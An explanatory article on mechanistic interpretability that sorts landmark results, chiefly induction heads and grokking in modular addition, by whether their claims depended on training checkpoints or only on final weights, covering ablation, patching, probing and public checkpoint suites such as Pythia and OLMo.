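# Which landmark interpretability results used training history and which used only final weights

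## What counts as using training history

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. The field exists because engineers write the procedure by which a network learns from examples, but the procedure sets millions or billions of numbers that no person chose. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

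Researchers can study what a network learned by examining only the final network, or by also examining copies saved during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) observe in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that most work on language models examines only the final network. The six well-known results discussed below differ in whether they used saved copies: induction heads, grokking in modular addition, the indirect object identification circuit, the board state inside Othello-GPT, features found by sparse autoencoders, and attribution graphs. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability needs these copies, and the disagreement is hard to judge without defining what it means for a result to use them.

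### How a language model predicts the next token

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model's software splits text into tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Interpretability researchers have closely studied GPT-2, which OpenAI trained only to predict the next token in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

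GPT-2 is a transformer, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. At each position, it gives the tokens so far weights that sum to one and brings forward a mixture of their information in those proportions. The MLP works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector already at that position, and this running total is called the residual stream. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, so researchers can ask how much any one of them contributed.

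After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If "are" has a logit 2 higher than "is", the network gives "are" about 7.4 times the probability. Many experiments use this logit difference to measure behaviour.

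The fixed numbers that govern all these steps are the network's weights, also called parameters. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, such as a head's output at the fifth word of a sentence, and they change with every text. Training changes only the weights. It starts with random weights, called the initialisation, and proceeds in steps. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of text, measures its prediction error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights at the end of training are the final weights, and a copy saved at any point during training is a checkpoint.

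The loss measures the network's prediction error. For one token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and the training program averages this over the batch. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 nats if the network gave the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave it one half, and 10.8 if it spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Small differences matter because a network whose loss is 0.1 nats lower gives the correct token about 10% more probability on (geometric) average.

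### Experiments on one set of weights

An ablation removes or neutralises a component to see what the network does without it. For example, a researcher might set an attention head's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many inputs, and measure how much the loss rises. A large rise is evidence that the network depends on the head, but it does not show what the head computes. A small rise does not prove that the head was doing nothing, since other components may compensate.

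Activation patching tests more narrowly whether a particular activation carries a particular piece of information that affects the output. Tigges and colleagues study subject-verb agreement, among other tasks. After "The keys on the cabinet" a network should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The key on the cabinet" it should prefer "is". A researcher runs the network on both phrases, then reruns it on the first with one activation copied from the second. If the preference swings towards "is", the copied activation carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and the network uses it.

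Researchers can use the same idea to test a whole circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. Tigges and colleagues replace the activations on every connection outside the proposed circuit with activations from the altered input and check whether the behaviour persists. They accept the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the full network's performance on the task. They concede that nobody has a definitive way to show that a circuit is complete.

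In probing, the researcher collects a network's activations and trains a small classifier, the probe, to read a property from them, such as whether the subject is plural or whether a word is a verb. Probing does not intervene in the network. A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Tigges and colleagues cite evidence that probes can capture features that the model does not use.

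All of these experiments need only one set of weights. They provide evidence about training only if the researcher repeats them on a second copy of the network.

### Checkpoints, retraining and records

Training history comes in three kinds, and the Pythia family of language models illustrates all of them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the models at the research organisation EleutherAI, and *Pythia* includes case studies of what such a family makes possible.

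"Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling" used training history by comparing checkpoints to see how a model's accuracy on a task relates to how often the task's terms occur in the training text. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, the two were correlated only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training.

Retraining experiments, which train a network again with one condition changed and compare the outcomes, also count as using training history. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7%, and separately the last 21%, of training on text in which they had changed most masculine pronouns to feminine ones. The retrained models scored lower on a targeted measure of gender bias. This kind of experiment supports a causal claim about the data, which checkpoints from a single run cannot do alone because everything changes together during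 the run.

The remaining kind of training history is the record of data and procedure: the texts the network saw, their order, the settings of the run, and the loss log. Biderman and colleagues used the known order of the data to test whether a passage's position in training affects how likely it is to be memorised, and found no effect.

The smallest use of a second point in time is the initialisation control, which runs the same analysis on a network with random, untrained weights. It exposes methods that find structure where the network has learned nothing. Probes are the standard worry, because even random weights preserve some information about the input word, and a flexible enough probe can learn to map words to labels by itself. In *PolyPythias*, a study of repeated training runs, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) penalise complicated probes and compare how compactly a probe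 can encode the labels using activations from the trained model and from the model at step 0. Only the improvement over step 0 counts towards what training added.

An initialisation control does not show what happened between the start and end of training. It also does not require saved initial weights, since anyone who knows the architecture can draw fresh random ones. A result that used only this control is therefore much closer to a study of final weights than to a study of a hundred checkpoints.

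### The removal test

To test whether a result depended on checkpoints, we can take one claim at a time and set aside every supporting finding that came from a checkpoint before the last. If the remaining findings don't support the claim as worded, the earlier checkpoints were essential. If they do, but the claim has lost some of its support, the earlier checkpoints were corroborating. If none of the supporting findings came from earlier checkpoints, those checkpoints were unused.

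The test removes every checkpoint except the last, including step 0, so it also removes initialisation controls. When a verdict rests only on such a control, the report should state this. Evidence from retraining experiments usually remains, because it tends to come from the final weights of the new networks. A claim can therefore depend on training history in the wider sense without using earlier checkpoints.

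Each claim needs its own verdict because a single paper often makes several kinds of claim, and one verdict for the whole paper would not describe any of them accurately. A paper may describe what a network computes, assert that a certain component causes a certain behaviour, and explain how that component arose. The first two claims concern one set of weights at one time, but the third concerns a change, which evidence from a single moment seldom establishes.

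In a hypothetical case, a researcher trains a small transformer on novels for 20,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 500. The training log shows a sudden drop in loss near step 6,000. Curious about the cause, she examines the finished network and finds an attention head that, from any position inside a quotation, attends to the opening quotation mark and raises the logit of the closing one. She reports what the head does, using attention patterns and output weights from the final network as evidence, so this claim does not use the checkpoints.

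She then claims that the finished network relies on the head to close quotations. When she ablates it, the loss on closing marks rises from 0.5 to 2.3 nats, so the typical probability of the right token falls from about 61% to 10%. She repeats the ablation on all the saved checkpoints, and it does damage only in those where the head already attends to opening marks. This makes a coincidence less likely, but the ablation of the final network supports the claim on its own, so the checkpoints are corroborating evidence.

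Her remaining claim is that the head formed between steps 5,500 and 6,500, from a head that had attended to the preceding token. All the evidence for this comes from saved checkpoints, which are essential here because the final weights don't show when the head changed or what it did before.

Now suppose she also trains new networks on the same novels with every long quotation cut out, and finds no such head at the end of any run. That supports a fourth claim, that long quotations in the training text cause the head to form. She uses no checkpoints, but she could not support this claim without a retraining experiment.

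The drop in loss that led her to look for the head doesn't affect any of these verdicts. Philosophers of science, following Hans Reichenbach, separate the context of discovery, how someone came upon an idea, from the context of justification, the grounds for accepting it. The removal test concerns only justification. Her first claim would be just as strong if she had found the head by chance. The test therefore ignores that a clue from the training log or a checkpoint may be the only reason anyone looked in the right place, and a result might never have been found without a checkpoint that the test counts as unused.

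### Where public checkpoints come from

Researchers can use only the checkpoints that somebody saved and shared, and for a long time developers shared very few. GPT-2 is the important example. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, the training data and the training code, citing the risk of misuse. It has since published a subset of the training text, but not the full dataset. OpenAI released finished weights in stages: a model of 124 million parameters in February, one of 355 million in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model towards the end of the year. Anyone studying OpenAI's own GPT-2 therefore has final weights but no checkpoints from training.

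Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) trained substitutes for GPT-2 small and medium. It trained each design five times on OpenWebText, an open dataset, using different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run). Each run lasted 400,000 steps and saved 610 checkpoints. The full collection came to 22 terabytes, so the first public release included only a small part, with the rest available on request. These models share GPT-2's general design but not its data or starting weights, and the team modified the attention calculation to stop runs from crashing. Findings about how a component forms in them may therefore not hold for GPT-2 itself.

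Pythia followed in 2023, with models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained once on a public collection of English text called the Pile and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Biderman and colleagues called this far more than any other public suite offered, which overlooks the Stanford runs. Pythia's main advantage is that all its models were trained on their data in the same order, and a researcher can reconstruct exactly what each checkpoint had been trained on. The closely spaced early checkpoints also matter, because when something forms between two checkpoints, researchers can compare only the model before and after.

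A single training run per model cannot show whether another run would follow the same history. To test this, van der Wal and colleagues trained the PolyPythias, which comprise nine further runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and provide about 7,000 new checkpoints. Accuracy and the timing of learning were similar across seeds, except in two outlying runs at the largest size. Individual answers varied more. On multiple-choice questions, models that differed only in seed had an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

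The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has since taken the same approach to larger models. *OLMo* (2024) included more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, along with the full training corpus and tools that show which text the model saw at each step. OLMo 2 followed in November 2024 and Olmo 3 a year later, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026). In *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promises traceability back to the training data. The checkpoints used in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) start at step 0 for Pythia, GPT-2 small and Olmo 3 but at step 1,000 for OLMo 2. Ai2's newest family, described in *Introducing Olmicro*, has five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and is intended for researchers with modest computing budgets.

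The availability of checkpoints also affects which networks researchers study. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, used OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia and two models from LLM360, a similar project, because their checkpoints are public. When a developer publishes only a model's final weights, outsiders can still run an initialisation control, and can train a similar network if they have the means, but only the developer has the original model's checkpoints, if they were kept.

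## Induction heads and in-context learning

An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated sequences. When token A is followed by token B in a text and A appears again, the head raises the probability that B comes next, a rule written as [A][B]…[A] → [B]. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found these heads in very small transformers and used the final weights to work out how they operate. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that such heads may be the main reason language models of any size predict better as a text gets longer. This broader proposal relies on checkpoints saved during training, more heavily for larger models.

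### How two heads complete a repeated sequence

An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To set how much position i draws on an earlier position j, the head takes the dot product of the query at i and the key at j. The softmax function, the same exponentiate-and-divide step that turns logits into probabilities, converts these scores into attention weights. The head then adds up the values in those proportions and multiplies the total by an output matrix. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, the steps are:

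q_i = W_Q x_i, k_j = W_K x_j, v_j = W_V x_j

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

output_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

Elhage and colleagues separately analyse an attention head's query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends, and its output-value circuit, which determines what the head carries forward.

Olsson and colleagues use the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* as a test passage, in which "Mrs" appears again after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". To predict "D", the first token of "Dursley", a head at the new "Mrs" has to attend to an earlier "D" because that "D" followed "Mrs". In the first layer, the vector at "D" holds no information about the token before it, so no first-layer head can identify that "D" as the token that followed "Mrs".

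Two heads in different layers solve the problem together. At the earlier "D", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Mrs". In a later layer, the induction head builds its keys from this information and its query from the current token. At the new "Mrs", the query matches the key at "D", so the head attends there. Its output-value circuit then raises the logit of the attended token, "D".

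Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. With the attention weights held fixed, the network's logits are a sum of terms, one for each path from an input token to the output. Each term is a product of weight matrices, which a researcher can multiply out and read. A network with no layers can learn only which tokens tend to follow a given token. One layer adds skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely". Each skip-trigram applies only to particular tokens, but an induction head works for almost any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

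The evidence for this mechanism is in the trained weights. A matrix whose eigenvalues are mostly positive tends to map a token's vector to something similar. According to Olsson and colleagues, the induction heads in these small networks have mostly positive eigenvalues in both circuits. The query-key product matches a token with an earlier copy of itself, and the output-value product promotes the token that the head attends to. A researcher can calculate both products from one trained network. The finding that induction heads occur with two layers but not with one comes from comparing networks of different depths, so it doesn't use earlier checkpoints either.

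Olsson and colleagues published comments from two outside researchers who had checked their findings on other networks. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his group had replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer attention-only models with idealised ones. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The textbook description therefore covers most, but not all, of what the induction head does.

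Tom Lieberum found heads that behave like induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some heads in GPT-2 produce the same behavior through a different mechanism. An early head attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. Induction heads are also part of the circuit GPT-2 small uses to predict names, which a later section covers.

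### Measuring learning from context

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few worked examples of a task before a new one for the model to complete. Olsson and colleagues use it more broadly, for any fall in loss as the model gets further into a text. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative when the model predicts later tokens better, though the paper usually reports the gap without the minus sign. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 49% more probability, on geometric average, at position 500 than at position 50.

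The choice of the 50th and 500th tokens for the in-context learning score is somewhat arbitrary, but "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that other positions lead to the same conclusions. A more serious drawback is that the score combines everything a model gains from context. A model could improve on it by repeating names, picking up the topic, or learning a task from examples.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that the definition applies to large models, whose weights are much harder to analyse. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of that token (copying). The tokens are random so that no other regularity in the text can guide the head to the right place.

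The study covers 34 transformers, with one training run each. Twelve are small models with one to six layers, half of them with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues trained these for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved 200 snapshots of each. Six are full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and each has only 14 or 15 snapshots. The rest are copies of the small models trained on a dataset of books, and a set of models with a modified architecture. Olsson and colleagues use these models to make six arguments, and they rate the strength of each argument separately for small and large models.

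### The phase change

In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score changed abruptly early in training. Before the change, the gap in loss between token 50 and token 500 was less than 0.15 nats. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. The change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for the large models was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. One-layer models never developed much in-context learning.

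Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues scored each head by the share of its attention that went to the correct token on repeated random text. Some heads' scores rose abruptly from low to high in models with two or more layers, but none did in one-layer models. The loss curve also has a visible bump at this point and flattens steadily everywhere else. Chris Olah, one of the team, first noticed the bump in a two-layer model, then asked which predictions had changed most and made the link to in-context learning. Training history therefore contributed to the discovery as well as the evidence.

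The predictions that changed are the ones an induction head would affect. In the *Harry Potter* passage, models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". A general improvement in the model would not produce this mistake. Olsson and colleagues also recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and plotted the snapshots along the two directions in which these losses varied most. The path of each multi-layer model turned sharply in the same window.

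Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings that seemed to account for the window, though such a change could have produced all of these effects at once. The small models also changed in the same way on the books dataset. However, the technical notes place the change in the small models at 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlaps with the learning rate's rise until 1.5 billion. One-layer models on the same schedule had no phase change, so the schedule alone cannot explain it.

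Olsson and colleagues take more seriously the possibility that induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning share a cause. The phase change may be the point at which a model learns to compose layers, so that heads in later layers can use what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. Induction heads would then form, but so might many other mechanisms that need several heads. Some of those could account for part of the improvement, and the timing would look the same.

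A constant score also doesn't show that the mechanism stayed the same. The loss at token 50 kept falling after the phase change, so the model had to keep improving its predictions later in the text to maintain the gap of 0.4 nats, which may have required new mechanisms. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues consider their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

### Smeared keys

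To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues retrained small models with a modification that makes induction heads easier to form. A standard induction head needs two layers only because its keys must contain information about the preceding token. In the "smeared key" architecture, each head h mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before:

k̃_j = σ(α_h) k_j + (1 − σ(α_h)) k_{j−1}

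Here α_h is a learned number, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If σ(α_h) is near 0, the key at each position describes the token before it, information the previous-token head would otherwise supply. A single layer can then perform induction.

If induction heads cause the jump in the score, a one-layer model with smeared keys should have a phase change, and deeper models with smeared keys might have theirs earlier. The one-layer model did develop in-context learning, while an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through the change earlier than its control.

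This experiment weakens the simplest form of the shared-cause explanation. A one-layer model has no layers to compose, so the jump cannot require learning to compose them. The experiment does not rule out a shared cause in deeper models, where composition makes many other mechanisms possible. Smeared keys also help any head that benefits from knowing the preceding token, not only induction heads. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly increased in-context learning, but they rate the experiment as weak evidence about large models.

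### Ablations in the small models

Olsson and colleagues describe ablation as by far their strongest evidence in the cases where they could use it. They first ran the network and saved all its attention patterns. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the saved patterns forced into place, so the removal could change what later heads carried forward but not where they attended. They repeated this for the heads of the small models across the training snapshots. A six-layer model has 72 heads, so 200 snapshots require 14,400 ablations, and they ran more than 50,000 in all.

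In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score, because the score measures how much predictions improve with more context, and a model that predicts worse by other means has more room to improve.

Ablation is unusually informative in these models because, with the attention patterns fixed, the logits are nearly a sum of one contribution per head and one term that depends only on the current token. That term cannot use context, so all in-context learning must come from the heads, and subtracting a head's contribution measures its share.

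MLPs make ablations harder to interpret because they can combine the outputs of several heads, so the heads' effects no longer simply add up. Removing a head can also damage an MLP by shifting its inputs, even if the head had no useful role. Olsson and colleagues therefore treat the ablations as only suggestive that induction heads supply the majority of in-context learning in small models with MLPs. The results they cannot explain include a four-layer model with MLPs in which no head stood out as sharply as in the other models, and a six-layer model with MLPs in which removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction.

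"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for its full-scale models. Larger models have more heads, and each ablation takes more computation, so the computation needed for a complete set grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33. A model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much.

### The largest models

The case that induction heads supply most in-context learning in large models depends on the pattern over training, which was recorded at only a few points. Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of the full-scale models at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on. For the four smaller models, only one snapshot, at about 4.3 billion tokens, falls inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, so two changes that seem simultaneous could be far apart. Olsson and colleagues note that coincidence is weaker evidence with only 15 points in time.

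Other evidence comes from individual heads in the trained models. The 40-layer model, with 13 billion parameters, has heads that copy random sequences and also perform more abstract tasks. One helps to translate. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation comes next. Another works on lists in which each line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, then ends with a colon and a number for that combination. At the colon, about 65% of the head's attention goes to earlier lines with the same combination.

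These heads suggest that induction generalises from [A][B]…[A] → [B] to cases where the earlier tokens only resemble the later ones, but they are just three chosen examples. The translation head scores only 0.20 on the copying test, against 0.89 for a head that copies literally, so it fits the definition of an induction head loosely. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as showing plausibility.

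Induction heads match keys with queries, so there is reason to expect that they can match abstract features as easily as exact tokens, if earlier layers provide those features. They almost certainly contribute to in-context learning, because copying what followed earlier occurrences of a token must help wherever text repeats. This reasoning does not establish how large the contribution is.

The remaining argument is from continuity. Models of every size above one layer go through the same kind of phase change, form induction heads, and end with a score of about 0.4 nats, so the simplest explanation is that the same mechanism operates in all of them. Olsson and colleagues point out the weakness in this argument. Larger models have more heads and can support mechanisms that small ones can't, and if these also form during the phase change, they could together account for more of the improvement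 than induction heads do. The equal scores are also puzzling, because large models predict better than small ones at every position. They gain most of that advantage in the first ten tokens, before the measured stretch begins.

### The removal test by model size

If we set aside every snapshot except the last, the claims fare differently.

| Claim | Evidence left from final weights | Earlier checkpoints |
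|---|---|---|
| A previous-token head and an induction head together complete repeated sequences | Weight analysis of small networks | Unused |
| Induction heads supply most in-context learning in small attention-only models | Ablations of the finished models | Corroborating |
| Induction heads supply most in-context learning in small models with MLPs | Ablations, which are only suggestive | Corroborating |
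| Induction heads contribute something in full-scale models | Example heads and the known mechanism | Corroborating |
| Induction heads supply most in-context learning in full-scale models | Three example heads, equal final scores and an analogy with small models | Essential |
| Induction heads and in-context learning arise in the same window | None | Essential |

The smeared-key experiment needed training history for only one of its two results. The finished one-layer networks are enough to show that the modification makes in-context learning possible, so that result required retraining but no earlier checkpoints. The claim that the two-layer model changed sooner requires a record of training.

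Without training checkpoints, the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning in full-scale models would rest almost entirely on an analogy to smaller models. Even with the checkpoints, Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence for it as medium and correlational. Direct experiments on the full-scale models took too much compute, so the conclusion is least secure for them and checkpoints were essential.

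### How the parts of an induction head form

Olsson and colleagues showed when induction heads appear, but not why they appear so suddenly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this question in two-layer attention-only transformers on an artificial task. Each sequence contains two images, each followed by its label, then a third image from the same class as one of the first two, and the network has to give the matching label. Because the labels are random in each sequence, the network can succeed only by using the context. Its accuracy first plateaued at 50%, when it was guessing between the two labels present, and then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

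To find the cause of the jump, Singh and colleagues trained new networks while clamping part of the computation, which means holding some activations at the values a finished circuit would produce. They called the method "artificial optogenetics", after a neuroscience technique that switches neurons on and off with light. If clamping a part removes the plateau and the jump, then learning that part helped cause them.

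As a toy model, suppose a network must learn three numbers, a, b and c, whose product should be 1, and its loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc), and likewise for b and c. While all three are close to zero, each barely changes, so the loss stays on a plateau. Once they have grown a little, each speeds up the others and the loss falls suddenly. If we fix b and c at their final values from the start, a approaches its target smoothly, with no plateau.

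The network behaved similarly. When Singh and colleagues supplied a perfect previous-token attention pattern from the first step, the jump changed little. When they supplied everything the first layer does, it became much sharper, lasting about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The curve became smooth only when they clamped more parts of the network. They conclude that three subcircuits interact: the first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the induction head matches its query with the right key, and the induction head copies the label to the output. Earlier work focused on the first two and often assumed that copying the label was easy.

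Experiments that varied the data supported this division. The phase change came later with more image classes, because matching took longer to learn, and with more labels, because copying took longer. Singh and colleagues suggest that a language model with a larger vocabulary might form induction heads later for the same reason. They have not tested this, and a two-layer network trained on a synthetic task is very different from a language model.

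Their network had eight heads in its second layer. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, even though that head alone achieved 98%, and removing any other head made almost no difference. Several heads performed the same task and could replace one another, which adds to the doubt about the ablations in models with MLPs.

Clamping experiments retrain the model, so they do not fit neatly into the usual categories of checkpoint and final-weight studies. Their main evidence is the loss log of each new run.

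Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, approached the same question mathematically. In their task, the network receives N item-label pairs and must predict the label of one of the items. They first trained an ordinary two-layer transformer and read the induction mechanism from its final weights. They then simplified the architecture by keeping each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the residual stream. The simplified network has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vector for an item or label. They proved that, under certain assumptions, training keeps these weights within a 19-dimensional subspace.

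In experiments, only three of the 19 dimensions accounted for the induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the queried item attend to the matching label, and one outputs the label. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three change, the network learned in almost the same way, but slightly faster.

They then proved that the three steps always emerge in the reverse of the order in which the network uses them. The output step emerges first, after a time proportional to N. With untrained attention, each layer returns an average of everything in the context. The right label makes up a small part of that average, so passing it on helps a little. The matching step comes next and takes a time proportional to N², because the untrained first layer provides only a faint signal about which item precedes which label. Once both steps are in place, the previous-token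 step receives a strong training signal and forms quickly. The total training time is also proportional to N², so for long contexts, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it.

These proofs require that all weights start at zero and that the inputs are at right angles to one another. The proof of the timing also requires that the question always concerns the last pair and that only the three dimensions can change. Real language models meet none of these conditions. The result still illustrates what final weights leave out, because the finished network contains all three parts but no trace of the order in which they formed. Other researchers have divided the training of small transformers into stages using a measure called the local learning coefficient, which is discussed later with the results that began from training history.

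### What happens after the heads have formed

The public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo let researchers follow induction heads through the training of larger models on ordinary text. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) did this for three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, an Ai2 model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Xu tested every head at about ten points in training and counted it as an induction head if its attention to the correct position was at least 50 times the level at other positions.

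Induction heads formed early in all three models and reached their final number of three to six within the first 6 to 25 billion tokens. In Pythia 1B, the strongest head scored about 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion. A separate calibration at 2.1 billion tokens found a head that scored 125. This suggests the change happened between 1 and 2 billion tokens, within the range Olsson and colleagues give for their small models.

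The set changed much more in membership than in size. Only about a third of the heads that were in the first or final set were in both. In OLMoE, the scores of the two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 times and 1. In Pythia, a head that was not among the first induction heads later reached 113 times the baseline. Some heads that lost the pattern became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text, and ablation indicated that they no longer contributed to induction. Others came to detect repeated tokens and still contributed, although they no longer counted as induction heads under Xu's attention test.

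Xu's study is a single-author preprint. Each set has so few heads that one more or less changes the overlap considerably, and the overlap varied between 0.2 and 0.5 depending on the threshold. Even so, the finding supports the warning from Olsson and colleagues that a score can stay steady while the mechanism behind it changes. It also limits what researchers can infer about a finished model from a checkpoint, since a researcher who identified OLMoE's induction heads early in training would have the wrong ones by the end.

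A 2023 paper, also led by Singh, found that in-context learning can fade with further training in settings where the task has more than one solution. Singh and colleagues began their study of induction heads partly in the hope of explaining this, but they leave the explanation to future work. Someone who examined only the final weights of such a network would have no reason to suspect that it had ever learned from context.

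Later work also questions whether induction heads drive few-shot learning, a narrower sense of in-context learning that the score of Olsson and colleagues does not isolate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads in 12 language models with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The ablations indicate that few-shot performance depends mainly on function vector heads, especially in larger models. Olsson and colleagues measured the fall in loss over a whole text, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, and speculated that induction helps function vector heads to form. The ablations need only a finished model, but showing that one kind of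 head grew out of the other requires checkpoints from training.

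## Grokking in modular addition

In grokking, a neural network first answers its training examples perfectly but does badly on unseen ones, then becomes accurate on those too after much more training on the same examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*, using small transformers trained on arithmetic tables. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out from the final weights how such a network does its arithmetic. They then used that knowledge, along with checkpoints saved during training, to find out what changed inside the network during the delay before it generalised.

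### The delay

Modular addition wraps around to zero when the sum reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock, for example, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Modulo 113, 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 exceeds 113 by 17.

Power and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on part of the table for an operation such as modular addition and tested them on the remaining entries. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 50 comes after 49. Their most dramatic example was division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. Networks trained on less data took longer to generalise. In one task, when the network saw 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point increased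 the typical time to generalise by 40–50%.

Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons in its MLP. Given two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, it had to predict their sum modulo 113. The training set contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set, with a weight decay of 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. The network soon fitted its training pairs, but its accuracy on the other 70% took about 10,000 epochs to reach nearly 100%.

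### Addition as rotation

The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. The number a sits at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes round the circle. A full turn leaves an angle unchanged, so the sum wraps around at 113.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. If x is the angle of a and y is the angle of b, it can combine them using two standard identities:

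cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then compares the result with every candidate answer c, whose angle is z:

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other candidate. The network sums this over several frequencies to produce the logit for c. Nanda and colleagues call this procedure the Fourier multiplication algorithm.

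The two identities for a + b require multiplying one input's cosine or sine by the other's, which a purely linear layer cannot do. An attention head can, because it multiplies its attention weights by the information it carries forward, and both depend on the input. Two of the four heads compute products this way, and the MLP computes the rest. The comparison with c needs only fixed multipliers, so the output weights can perform it.

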